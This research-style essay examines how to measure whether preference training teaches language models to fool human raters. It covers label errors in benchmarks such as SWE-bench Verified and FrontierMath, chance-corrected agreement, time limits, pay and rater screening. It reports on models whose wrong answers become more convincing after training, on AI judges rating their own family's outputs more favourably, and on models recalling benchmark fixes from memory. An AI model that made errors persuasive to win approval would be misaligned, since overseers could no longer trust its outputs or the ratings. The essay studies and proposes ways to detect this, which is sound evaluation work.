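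Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that paid annotators may change for a different reason. They propose that people who work for long periods under strain, or with distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the judgments comes from people in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, then the preference in the whole dataset shifts by

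shift = f × δ

Adding raters does not reduce this bias. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, the shift is 3 points. For two otherwise equal answers, the reward model would score the validating one about 0.12 higher. Under ideal training with a penalty of weight λ on drift from the starting model, the odds of producing that answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), which is more than three if λ is 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to any consistent bias, including the modest preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, so a small gap in preference data can become large in a trained model.

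All of these values are illustrative. The algebra is sound under its assumptions, and there is published evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no findings about the state of RLHF annotators. They make five predictions and propose a set of measures of emotional style and a pilot study, not yet run, on three publicly released stages of one model, Tülu 3 8B. The pilot would test whether the measures work, but the researchers say it could not show whether strain caused any difference. Showing that would require annotators' rating histories and working conditions, which companies do not publish, or a controlled experiment that induces stress.

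### Data that would link feedback to training

Preference data show what training would reward, and conversation logs show what a trained model does, but neither shows whether the training caused the behavior. A model in the logs may flatter its users because of human feedback, its pretraining data, or its standing instructions.

| What the records lack | Why it matters | Data that would supply it |
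|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | A preferred answer may be right or only convincing | Expert checks of random samples of both approved and rejected answers |
| A random choice of prompts and ratings | Users decide what to ask, and whether to rate it | Requests for a rating after randomly chosen conversations |
| The model before training | The pattern may be older than the feedback | The starting model's answers to the same prompts, rated blind in the same period |

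Potts and Sudhof showed that replaying old prompts on other models is practical, but their newer models differed from the old ones in far more than human feedback. A developer could isolate the effect of user ratings by training two versions of an update that differ only in whether those ratings contribute to the reward, and randomly assigning users to them. In the GPT-4o case, this would have separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of memory and fresher data. Experts could then check a sample of conversations from each version to see whether the ratings had improved the answers or only made users like them more.

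Outsiders rarely have access to a company's starting model or its users. They could run a smaller audit with Tülu 3, whose versions from before and after preference training are both public. They could put both versions on a voting site, where people would ask their own questions and judge each answer separately.

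## Whether expert and gold-standard labels are right

All of these designs compare raters' verdicts with a judgment that the researchers treat as true. In an audit of user feedback, that judgment comes at the end, when experts check a sample of answers. If the gold label is wrong, the rater appears to have made the error. For example, a rater who approves a correct answer that the key marks as wrong is counted as fooled by the model.

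### Where gold labels come from

Untimed readers set the QuALITY answer key before any model had argued for an answer, so no model could have influenced them. New readers' majority vote differed from the key on 6.5% of sampled questions, but this is only a rough guide to how often the key is wrong, because some of those differences will be the new readers' mistakes.

Unit tests are also written before the output, but they cover only what their author thought of. Tests that cover too little can miss a program's errors, and a test can also reject a correct program because it checks for something the problem statement doesn't require.

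Open-ended answers usually need expert judgment, as in sandwiching, and the experts may share the raters' blind spots.

Researchers can also serve as the standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment and trained labellers to apply the same criteria, because labellers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This agreement doesn't show that the standard was right, and 73% is not very high for a choice between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%.

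### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa expresses how far two judges' agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each judge gave verdicts at random in their own usual proportions. If chance agreement was 50%, the 73% agreement among the researchers who built the summarisers gives a kappa of 0.46.

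Chance inflates raw agreement most when one verdict dominates. Two experts who each call 90 of 100 answers wrong would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers if they assigned those verdicts at random. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. If each had called half of the answers wrong, the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged short answers by five language models to exam-style medical questions. On the 200 questions that all ten judged, pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, depending on the model, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Raw agreement was highest (89.1%) on answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only about one time in seven. The physicians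 agreed less often (82.9%) on answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was slightly higher (0.66 against 0.62). Raw agreement was higher for the small model mostly because its answers were so often plainly wrong.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of answers that are right as well as on how often the experts err. Suppose two experts each misjudge a random 10% of answers. They will agree on 82% of answers whatever the model's accuracy, but kappa will be 0.64 if half of the answers are right and 0.39 if one in ten is. In a study that compares a model before and after training, kappa could therefore change only because the model's accuracy changed. Philipp and colleagues also report an adjusted version, 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. It sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the share of right answers. Publishing raw agreement, kappa and the share of answers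 judged right lets readers see which of them changed.

Other clinical panels show similar gaps. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, asked three medical professionals to score 59 answers to questions from pregnant women in India. On correctness, 78% of scores fell within half a point of the other experts' average on a three-point scale, but a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was only 0.45. The scores clustered near the top of the scale, so experts could give similar scores without agreeing on which answers were weaker. The kappa is imprecise because the pairs of experts had between 18 and 39 answers in common.

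Graders can have a high agreement coefficient even if some are consistently stricter than others. In Zhou, Shi and colleagues' *MedRealMM* (2026), a physician panel and three AI judges applied the same criteria to replies from an online medical consultation. Their verdicts agreed well by Gwet's AC1 (0.81 to 0.83), a statistic that is less affected when most verdicts are the same. Yet the physicians gave the replies an average score of 59%, against 49% to 53% from the AI judges. In a study of rater exploitation, if the gold standard were as lenient as the physicians, more of the model's answers would count as correct and fewer raters would appear to have been fooled.

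### Audits that found faulty labels

Agreement among experts is weak evidence that an answer key that everyone has accepted is correct. Two audits in 2026 found many errors in keys that experts had already vetted.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems taken from open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to screen out faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any issue they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

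In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never gave, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. In one case, the description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

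The auditors chose these 138 problems because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% figure overstates the error rate of the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty, which is still a lot given that three reviewers had checked each problem.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, fared worse. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a page by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The changelog does not separate wrong answers from other faults, such as ambiguous questions, so the share of wrong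 gold labels may be lower than 42%.

Both benchmarks are much harder than QuALITY, and few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist days to solve. But studies of exploitation need tasks on which raters can be fooled, which pushes researchers towards questions whose answer keys are hardest to get right.

Checklists pose a different problem because they can require more than a good answer contains. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,500 medical cases with 30 criteria written by physicians. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians scored the answers. On average the answers met 34% of the criteria, and at least three-quarters of the answers met fewer than half. If the gold label required half of the criteria,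 a rater who approved these physicians' answers would usually be counted as fooled. Zheng and colleagues instead set the threshold for credit at the physicians' average, about 10 of the 30 criteria.

### Random label errors and the false positive rate

Faulty labels do more than blur the results, because the false positive rate depends on them in a way that changes with the model's accuracy. Let c be the model's true correctness, f the share of wrong answers that raters approve, h the share of right answers that they approve, and e the share of gold labels that are wrong at random. Then

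measured false positive rate = [(1 − c)(1 − e)f + c·e·h] / [(1 − c)(1 − e) + c·e]

The term c·e represents the correct answers that the key marks as wrong. Raters rightly approve most of these, and the study records each approval as a mistake.

Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and 10% of gold labels are wrong. That error rate is realistic for a single expert. If each question in the German study had one true verdict and the physicians erred independently, their average agreement of 84% would imply that each was wrong about 9% of the time. For 1,000 answers:

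| True correctness | Wrong answers labelled wrong | Right answers labelled wrong | Approved by raters | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 135 + 45 = 180 | 36% |
| 80% | 180 | 80 | 54 + 72 = 126 | 48% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | about 99 | 71% |

Raters are equally hard to fool in all three rows. But a developer whose model improved from 50% to 80% correctness would see the false positive rate rise by 12 points and might conclude that training had made its errors more convincing. Signal detection would give the same false impression, because measured sensitivity, d′, would fall from 1.35 to 1.23 while true sensitivity stayed at 1.81.

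Wrong labels cannot explain the increases that Wen and colleagues reported, because correctness hardly changed in their main runs. Their matching of questions also removes most of the spurious rise that wrong labels can cause. When questions have two options, the mislabelled questions in the matched set are those on which the model chose the true answer both before and after training. Raters approve these answers at a high rate both times, so including them makes a real effect look smaller.

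In the rerun by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. At those accuracies, if 10% of the key were wrong and the two versions' errors were independent, about a fifth of the matched questions would be mislabelled. A true rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 50% would then appear as a rise of about 16 points instead of 20.

The direction of the label errors also matters. The narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified fail correct programs, which inflates the false positive rate much as in the table. Thin tests pass wrong programs, which removes them from the sample of wrong programs. The removed programs are probably the subtly wrong ones, which also get past the raters, so the raters look better than they are. If the removed programs were a random selection, the study would only lose some of its sample.

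### Errors that experts and raters share

That last case is the hardest to deal with. If experts fall for the same features as raters, they will label the most successful deceptions correct, so those deceptions won't show up in the data as errors.

Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers both before and after training, but training makes the wrong answers more convincing to raters and experts. For simplicity, assume experts label every right answer correctly and are fooled only by answers that also fool raters.

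| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that fool raters | 30 | 50 |
| Of these, wrong answers that also fool experts | 6 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that experts label wrong | 94 | 70 |
| Of these, approved by raters | 24 | 20 |
| Measured false positive rate | 26% | 29% |
| True false positive rate | 30% | 50% |
| Measured correctness | 53% | 65% |

The study would report a 12-point improvement with almost no increase in exploitation, although the model had not become any more accurate. Random label errors can make a model appear to exploit feedback when it doesn't, while shared errors can hide real exploitation, and collecting more data of the same kind corrects neither problem.

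High agreement among experts doesn't show that their labels are right, because two experts who believe the same invented statistic agree with each other and raise kappa. The same applies to AI judges. In MedRealMM, the AI judges agreed with each other (0.87 to 0.89) more than any of them agreed with the physicians. In the German study, four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them 8 to 16 points more favourably than models from other families did. An AI grader from the same family as the trained model is therefore a poor source of gold labels for that model.

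There is some evidence that judges share a typical rater's weakness. An early version of the AI judge that Jha and colleagues used rewarded fluent but unsupported claims and marked down answers that admitted uncertainty. It agreed with the medical experts only 68% of the time. None of the clinical panels tested whether more persuasive wording changes human experts' verdicts, so they don't show how large the shared error is for people. In a simple experiment, researchers could give two groups of experts the same wrong answers, one group in the starting model's wording and the other in the trained model's, and compare how often each group marks them as correct.

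### Ways to get better labels

Adding experts works well against random mistakes. If three experts each err independently on 10% of answers, their majority errs on 2.8%. In the example with 80% correctness, the measured false positive rate falls from 48% with one expert to 36% with three and 32% with five, close to the true 30%. To save effort, Philipp and colleagues gave most questions to two physicians and called on another only when the first two left some answer without a majority, which happened for about 15% of answers. In the end, 2% of all answers had no verdict.

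But experts' errors are rarely independent. Three reviewers per problem missed the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, probably because a test that requires a function name the problem never states looks sensible beside the official solution. The German physicians declined to judge difficult questions far more often than easy ones (a median of 13.7% against 2.7%), so discarding answers on which experts disagree disproportionately removes the hard ones, where a persuasive error is most likely to succeed.

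Experts should not know how the raters voted, because a label influenced by the rater's verdict will hide the rater's mistakes. Nor should they see each other's labels or know which version of the model produced the answer. The German physicians worked independently and in random order, but they all saw the same reference answer from a set of study flashcards. The instructions offered it only as guidance, but a mistake on a card could still have misled the whole panel.

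This kind of blinding doesn't keep a persuasive answer from swaying the expert. To guard against that, experts can write down their own answer before reading the model's, which gives open-ended questions some of the protection that the QuALITY answer key has. This takes longer, and it works better for questions with a definite answer than for requests for advice.

Giving the judge the sources addresses shared errors more directly. Jha and colleagues improved their AI judge by giving it the guideline passages the chatbot had retrieved and asking whether they supported each claim, instead of letting it rely on its own knowledge. Experts can do the same by marking the passage that supports or contradicts each claim. An answer's fluency then affects the judgment less, although someone still has to find the relevant passage and notice anything the answer left out.

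Checking sources for every answer takes a lot of work, so researchers could concentrate on answers that raters approved and the key marks wrong. In the example with 80% correctness, there are 126 such answers per 1,000, and 72 are actually right. Correcting those labels lowers the measured false positive rate to 29%. The adjudicators should not know why they received these answers, and their set should include some answers that raters rejected. Otherwise they may learn to expect that the key is wrong, and the corrections can only make the model look less exploitative.

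Adjudication also needs a rule for borderline cases. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who met for two days to grade AI-written proofs. They passed proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to patch, but some proofs were borderline under that standard. A study of raters can report its results under both a strict and a lenient reading of such cases.

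For code, tests avoid the problem of persuasion, but the model must never have seen them. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a faulty test requires a particular function name, a model that remembers the name passes while an equally good program with another name fails, so the gold label partly measures memory. New tests also need to be run on several independently written correct programs, which would expose a test that accepts only one way of solving the problem.

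Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. For a set of 68 problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so no wording can make an invalid proof pass. The remaining weak point is the translation of each problem into Lean, which people still have to get right. Fifty of the 68 translations came from an existing project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

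## Time limits and working conditions in the laboratory and in production

A rater's verdict depends on how long the rater had to reach it, even when the answer key is sound. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. If their raters accepted wrong answers only because time ran out, the results are weak evidence of how training affects people who can check properly. The results matter much more if raters in production have similar time limits, because developers act on those raters' verdicts.

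The time limit was the same for both versions of the model, so it can't by itself explain why raters approved more wrong answers after training. But it could explain the size of the increase. A rater may spot a clumsy wrong answer within the first minute, but miss a polished one in three minutes of checking and catch it in fifteen.

In question answering, the time limit also applied only to the test. The reward models had learned from Chatbot Arena voters and from evaluators who worked without a time limit. In production, time constraints matter both for the ratings used to train a model and for the ratings used to evaluate it afterwards, and the three-minute limit reproduces only the constraint on evaluation.

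### Three minutes for a 15-minute passage

QuALITY's passages run from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, or 1,500 to 6,000 words by Pang and colleagues' estimate. An average passage is about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, a rater with three minutes can read 750 words, a fifth of the passage, and must spend some of that time reading the model's argument.

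Raters don't always need the whole passage. Pang and colleagues asked untimed annotators how much of the text each question required. On the harder half of the questions, annotators reported needing at least a long paragraph or two in 81.3% of responses, but a third of the passage or more in only 26.1%. A hurried rater has to find those paragraphs, and a model that quotes selectively can direct the rater to the wrong ones.

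The harder half consists of the questions that most annotators got wrong under a time limit. The majority vote of new readers with no time limit was right on 89.1% of these questions. Some questions probably landed in the harder half by chance, which exaggerates the improvement, but not by enough to explain it.

The untimed annotators spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions, or about three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues allowed the same time per question, but the untimed annotators had to read the passage only once for all 20. Researchers could get much better-informed verdicts for similar money by giving each rater several questions about one passage. However, this would be less realistic, because many real users check an answer against a document they have never read.

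### Why the researchers chose a short limit

Wen and colleagues call their limits "decent yet not redundant" and cite earlier practice, including *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). That experiment gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage and, in some conditions, arguments for two opposing answers. Parrish and colleagues were studying questions that people can answer from a long text only with a lot of time, so they wanted a task that judges could not solve by simply reading the passage. They concede that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked.

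Their experiment therefore supports using a short time limit to imitate raters who can't check everything, but it doesn't estimate how long real raters take.

Parrish and colleagues also tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a smaller group of judges and found almost no difference in accuracy. In the main study, most workers finished before the 90-second limit, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. But two minutes is enough to read only about a tenth of a 5,000-word story, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen at 15 minutes. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may have been too short.

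### Clocks and instructions in production

Companies seldom publish how long their raters spend on each item, and the available figures differ widely.

| Raters | Time per item | What they could consult |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, answers | Limit of 3 minutes | The passage |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Limit of 10 minutes | Tests they wrote and ran |
| McAleese and colleagues, code reviews | Median of about 50 minutes | Reference manuals, and the running code |
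| Google's Bard contractors, 2023 | Deadlines as short as 3 minutes | Their own knowledge or a quick web search |

The code reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They could decline a task, but McAleese and colleagues report that they declined only 4%, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken. Their 50 minutes is probably longer than reviewers spend on routine ratings, because they were writing a full review of the code. Even with that much time, they missed many of the inserted bugs, so time alone does not prevent such errors.

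The figure for Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, comes from *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report based on interviews with six contract workers and on internal documents. Pay started at $14 an hour. Workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws. Under their guidelines, they did not need "to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one example, a wrong release date for a Michael Jackson film counted as a minor fault.

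Under that instruction, a rater who notices the wrong date and approves the answer anyway has followed the guidelines and hasn't been fooled. Wen and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct, so their raters had no such reason to overlook an error. Ratings gathered under guidelines like Google's would mix errors that raters missed with errors they were told to forgive.

Later reports describe similar pressure on the people who rate Gemini. Tangermann summarises a Guardian investigation from September 2025 in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. Raters employed through the contractor GlobalLogic earned $16 to $21 an hour, and many described tight deadlines and changing guidelines. One said she had to work faster while rating material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

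In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told GlobalLogic that reviewers should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Under earlier guidelines, they were supposed to skip such prompts. Engadget was relaying a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. The change could noticeably affect ratings. Suppose a rater sees 100 wrong answers, 30 of them on unfamiliar subjects. If the rater skips those 30 and approves 21 of the other 70, the false positive rate is 30%. If the rater must judge all 100 and also approves half of the unfamiliar ones, the rate rises to 36%.

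Google disputes the importance of these ratings. In 2023 it told Bloomberg that they "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it has other ways of promoting accuracy. In 2025 it told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the raters' deadlines would not shape a reward model. But a developer who has people rate ten candidate versions and releases the best-rated one still selects for whatever those raters approve, though less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Google also told Bloomberg that it collects the ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models", which suggests that they have at least an indirect influence.

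Three minutes is therefore within the range reported for production, but how tight that limit is depends on the length of the task. A 300-word chatbot answer takes just over a minute to read, which leaves nearly two minutes for a quick search. In the same three minutes, a QuALITY rater can read less than a quarter of the source. None of these reports describes raters who had to check answers against a long document in three minutes, so the same limit may be tighter in the laboratory than in production.

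### Experiments that vary the time

Direct evidence on how time changes people's judgment of AI outputs is scarce. The closest recent experiment is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). Its 393 participants read seven documents about a town's contaminated water and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer of compensation. They had either 10 or 30 minutes; people in a pilot with no limit took 20 on average. Some participants could use a chatbot in the first third of the time, in the last third or throughout, and others had none.

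Afterwards, participants judged how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it favoured. Averaged over the four groups, they were right about 35% of the time after 10 minutes and 43% after 30. The effect of time was statistically significant (F(1,381) = 23.29, p < 0.001) and about half a standard deviation in size. Part of the gain may come from opening more documents, because answering "I didn't read this" scored zero.

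The essays suggest that extra time helps less when people start with an AI's text.

| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |

A rater who judges a model's answer also has the AI's text from the start, so a longer limit may help raters less than the reading-time calculation implies. But the evidence is indirect, because participants were writing an essay and had no wrong answer to catch. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document.

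In the study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers even with about 20 minutes per question. The study didn't vary the time, so it can't show whether five minutes would have been worse.

### How long unhurried raters take

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories over a week, working at their own pace. Each pair contained 800 to 1,200 words, which take about four minutes to read, and required six judgments. The students' median logged times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, so the fastest student must have skimmed many of the stories, even without a tight deadline.

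Pay may explain some of this. Each student received a flat $100 for the job, so at those median times the fastest earned about $55 an hour and the slowest about $14. Removing the time limit from a rating study will not produce careful reading if raters earn less per hour by reading carefully.

A deadline may affect approval and rejection differently. In the logs from *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters gave high ratings faster than low ones and took longer to judge qualities such as accuracy and completeness than to judge style and tone. A rater who has found no fault when time runs out may approve by default, and raters can usually see good style before they check the facts. High ratings may also be faster simply because good answers are easier to judge.

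Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, which works against this bias because a rater who ran out of time and said so lowered the false positive rate.

### Pay and fatigue

The laboratory raters were probably better paid than the Bard contractors. Wen and colleagues' question-answering raters earned $45 an hour by guessing and $60 by being right every time, if they used the full three minutes. At the 40.8% error rate measured on the starting model's answers in the general run, they earned about $48, only $3 more than by guessing. The payment rewarded accuracy, but raters who found the questions hard had little to gain from extra effort. Alba's sources described opaque performance reviews and pressure to move fast. Google disputed the claim that an automated system flagged them for being slow.

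Fatigue is harder to compare. The study by Wen and colleagues spread 150 hours of human work over dozens of people, whereas production raters may rate all day. The seven story readers kept a steady pace through all 60 pairs, and leaving out any one of them changed the overall preference rate by only 2 to 4 points. But a steady pace is weak evidence of steady care, because a tired reader can skim at a constant speed. Researchers could measure fatigue directly by planting equally difficult errors early and late in a session and comparing the catch rates.

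### A design that measures the whole curve

A single time limit gives one point on a curve. To find the rest, researchers can have raters judge the same answers under several limits. For QuALITY, suitable limits would be 3, 7, 15 and 30 minutes, which run from a fifth of the reading time to twice that time. For each limit t, the quantity of interest is the difference in false positive rate between the two versions of the model:

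gap(t) = f_trained(t) − f_start(t)

The questions should be ones that both versions got wrong. The table shows two possible results. The three-minute row uses rounded figures from the general run by Wen and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Limit | Starting model | Trained model, if the clock drives the effect | Trained model, if the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 47% | 70% | 70% |
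| 7 minutes | 40% | 55% | 64% |
| 15 minutes | 30% | 33% | 54% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 20% | 43% |

In the first case, the gap shrinks from 23 points to zero, so a developer could remove the problem by giving raters more time. In the second, it stays at about 23 points, so even raters who have read everything remain easier to fool than before training.

The curve also allows an estimate for production. If p_t is the share of production ratings made under limit t, then

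expected gap = Σ p_t × gap(t)

Suppose half of the ratings take 3 minutes, 30% take 7 and 20% take 15. The expected gap is about 17 points if time pressure causes the effect, and about 24 if the effect persists when raters have more time. Developers could take the actual distribution of rating times from their own logs, but outsiders would have to try several plausible ones.

Several details affect whether the curve is trustworthy:

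- Raters should learn the limit before they start each question, and each rater should work under every limit in random order, without seeing any question twice.
- Pay per hour should stay the same across limits, as it did in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues. Otherwise raters will rush through the long sessions.
- Researchers should record the time raters actually use, since many of the workers in the 90-second experiment stopped early.
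- A further group should answer the same questions under each limit without seeing a model's answer, which shows how much of the curve reflects the difficulty of the questions.
- To imitate production, raters can also judge helpfulness under guidelines like those for Bard, in a separate question from correctness.

With 100 questions, two versions of the model and one verdict at each limit, the main comparison would take at most 183 hours. Asking each rater for a provisional verdict after 3 minutes and a final one after 15 would take less time. But raters may spend the remaining time looking for support for their provisional verdict, as Recchia and colleagues suspected their raters did, which would make the curve look flatter than it is.

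Programming tasks need longer time limits, perhaps 10, 25 and 50 minutes. Raters in the original study used about nine of their ten minutes on average, so many must have been close to the limit when they gave their verdicts.

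## Who the raters are

The false positive rate depends on whom the researchers recruit, because two people who see the same answer for the same three minutes can still reach different verdicts. Researchers usually want the most careful participants they can find, but in a study of rater exploitation they are measuring the participants' weaknesses. Raters who are much sharper than the people whose approval a developer relies on will make a model look less exploitative than it is, and careless raters will make it look more exploitative.

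Outsiders can't easily match their raters to a developer's, because companies publish so little about the raters they use. Ouyang and colleagues sent InstructGPT's labellers a voluntary survey and got 19 replies. Three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how companies develop language models, found no such information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work.

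Two comparisons suggest how much the choice of raters matters. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained internal annotators and members of the public compared the same 209 pairs of outputs. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, only one group called a tie. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. The raters' personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27%. Neither study had correct answers to check the ratings against, so neither shows whether some groups are easier to fool.

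### The direction of each bias

The table compares recruited raters with the people whose approval the developer relies on. The directions of the differences are inferred from who is likely to take part and stay, not measured.

| Recruitment choice | Who is left | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay per item | People who work fast | Too high, if production pays for care |
| Bonus for correct verdicts | People who check more carefully | Too low, if production pays a flat rate |
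| Qualification test | Skilled or sceptical people | Too low |
| Screening by agreement with researchers | People who judge as the researchers do | Too low for errors the researchers notice, too high for errors they miss |
| Advertising for people to "find mistakes in AI answers" | Volunteers who already distrust AI | Too low |
| Long, tedious checking | People who approve quickly | Too high |

Most of these biases affect both versions of the model, so a comparison before and after training partly cancels them. Dropout is a bigger problem when each rater sees only one version. Suppose 100 raters judge each version. Half are careful and approve 20% of wrong answers, and half are quick and approve 60%, so the false positive rate is 40%. If the trained model's answers take longer to check and 20 careful raters give up, the rate among the remaining 80 rises to 45%, even though no rater has become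 easier to fool.

### Screening by agreement with researchers

Researchers screen labellers because untrained ones often prefer different outputs from the researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in early work labellers matched the researchers' choices among four outputs only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers matched each other about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 25% agreement.

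Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate raters by labelling a set of outputs themselves and comparing each candidate's labels with their own. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for ranking outputs and for flagging sensitive content. They also scored responses the candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked the candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

Such a test removes careless people, but it can also remove people who catch what the researchers missed. Suppose the researchers judge 100 outputs and are wrong about ten of them, which are persuasive errors that they took for good answers. Two candidates take the test:

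| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 outputs the researchers judged correctly | 72 | 72 |
| Right on the 10 the researchers got wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Agreement with the researchers | 74% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 74% |

Candidate A is the better judge but falls below the cutoff, while B passes. A pool of people like B will approve persuasive errors more often than an unscreened pool would. If the same researchers also supply the gold labels, the study will miss those errors.

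InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with each other less often than unscreened labellers from the same vendors did (72.6% of the time versus 77.3%).

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic invited experienced US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small paid tasks, to talk with its models. The researchers chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the guess that good writers would also be good judges. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful". They did not filter workers by agreement, and a later check found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Guessing between two responses would give 50%.

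This pool probably contained more people like candidate A and more careless people. The 63% figure doesn't distinguish between them, because someone who disagrees with a researcher may be better or worse at the task.

### What the ratings are for

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on the purpose of the ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators:

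- Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers and apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Designers should choose people who agree with them and may overrule them freely.
- Under evidence, annotators supply information that the designers lack. If it concerns a fact, such as whether an answer is true, they need expertise. If it concerns what a community thinks, they need to be a fair sample of it or good judges of its views.
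- Under authority, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public. Designers should choose them at random, and agreement among them is no test of quality.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's work as evidence because the crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. He finds that both projects mixed the two roles somewhat. For example, Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which made their judgments less independent.

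A study of rater exploitation needs two groups of people. Experts write the gold labels, which serve as evidence about the facts, so researchers should choose people with expertise for this role. Raters show how a certain population judges, so they should be typical of that population. Testing raters against gold labels and keeping the best makes them less typical, though such testing is sensible for the experts.

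### Raters who contradict themselves

All three roles assume that a rater's verdict reflects a settled judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Position*, which argues that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences. They used two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM, in the second of which people scored a model's replies on a 100-point scale. In both, they looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical items at least 15 points apart.

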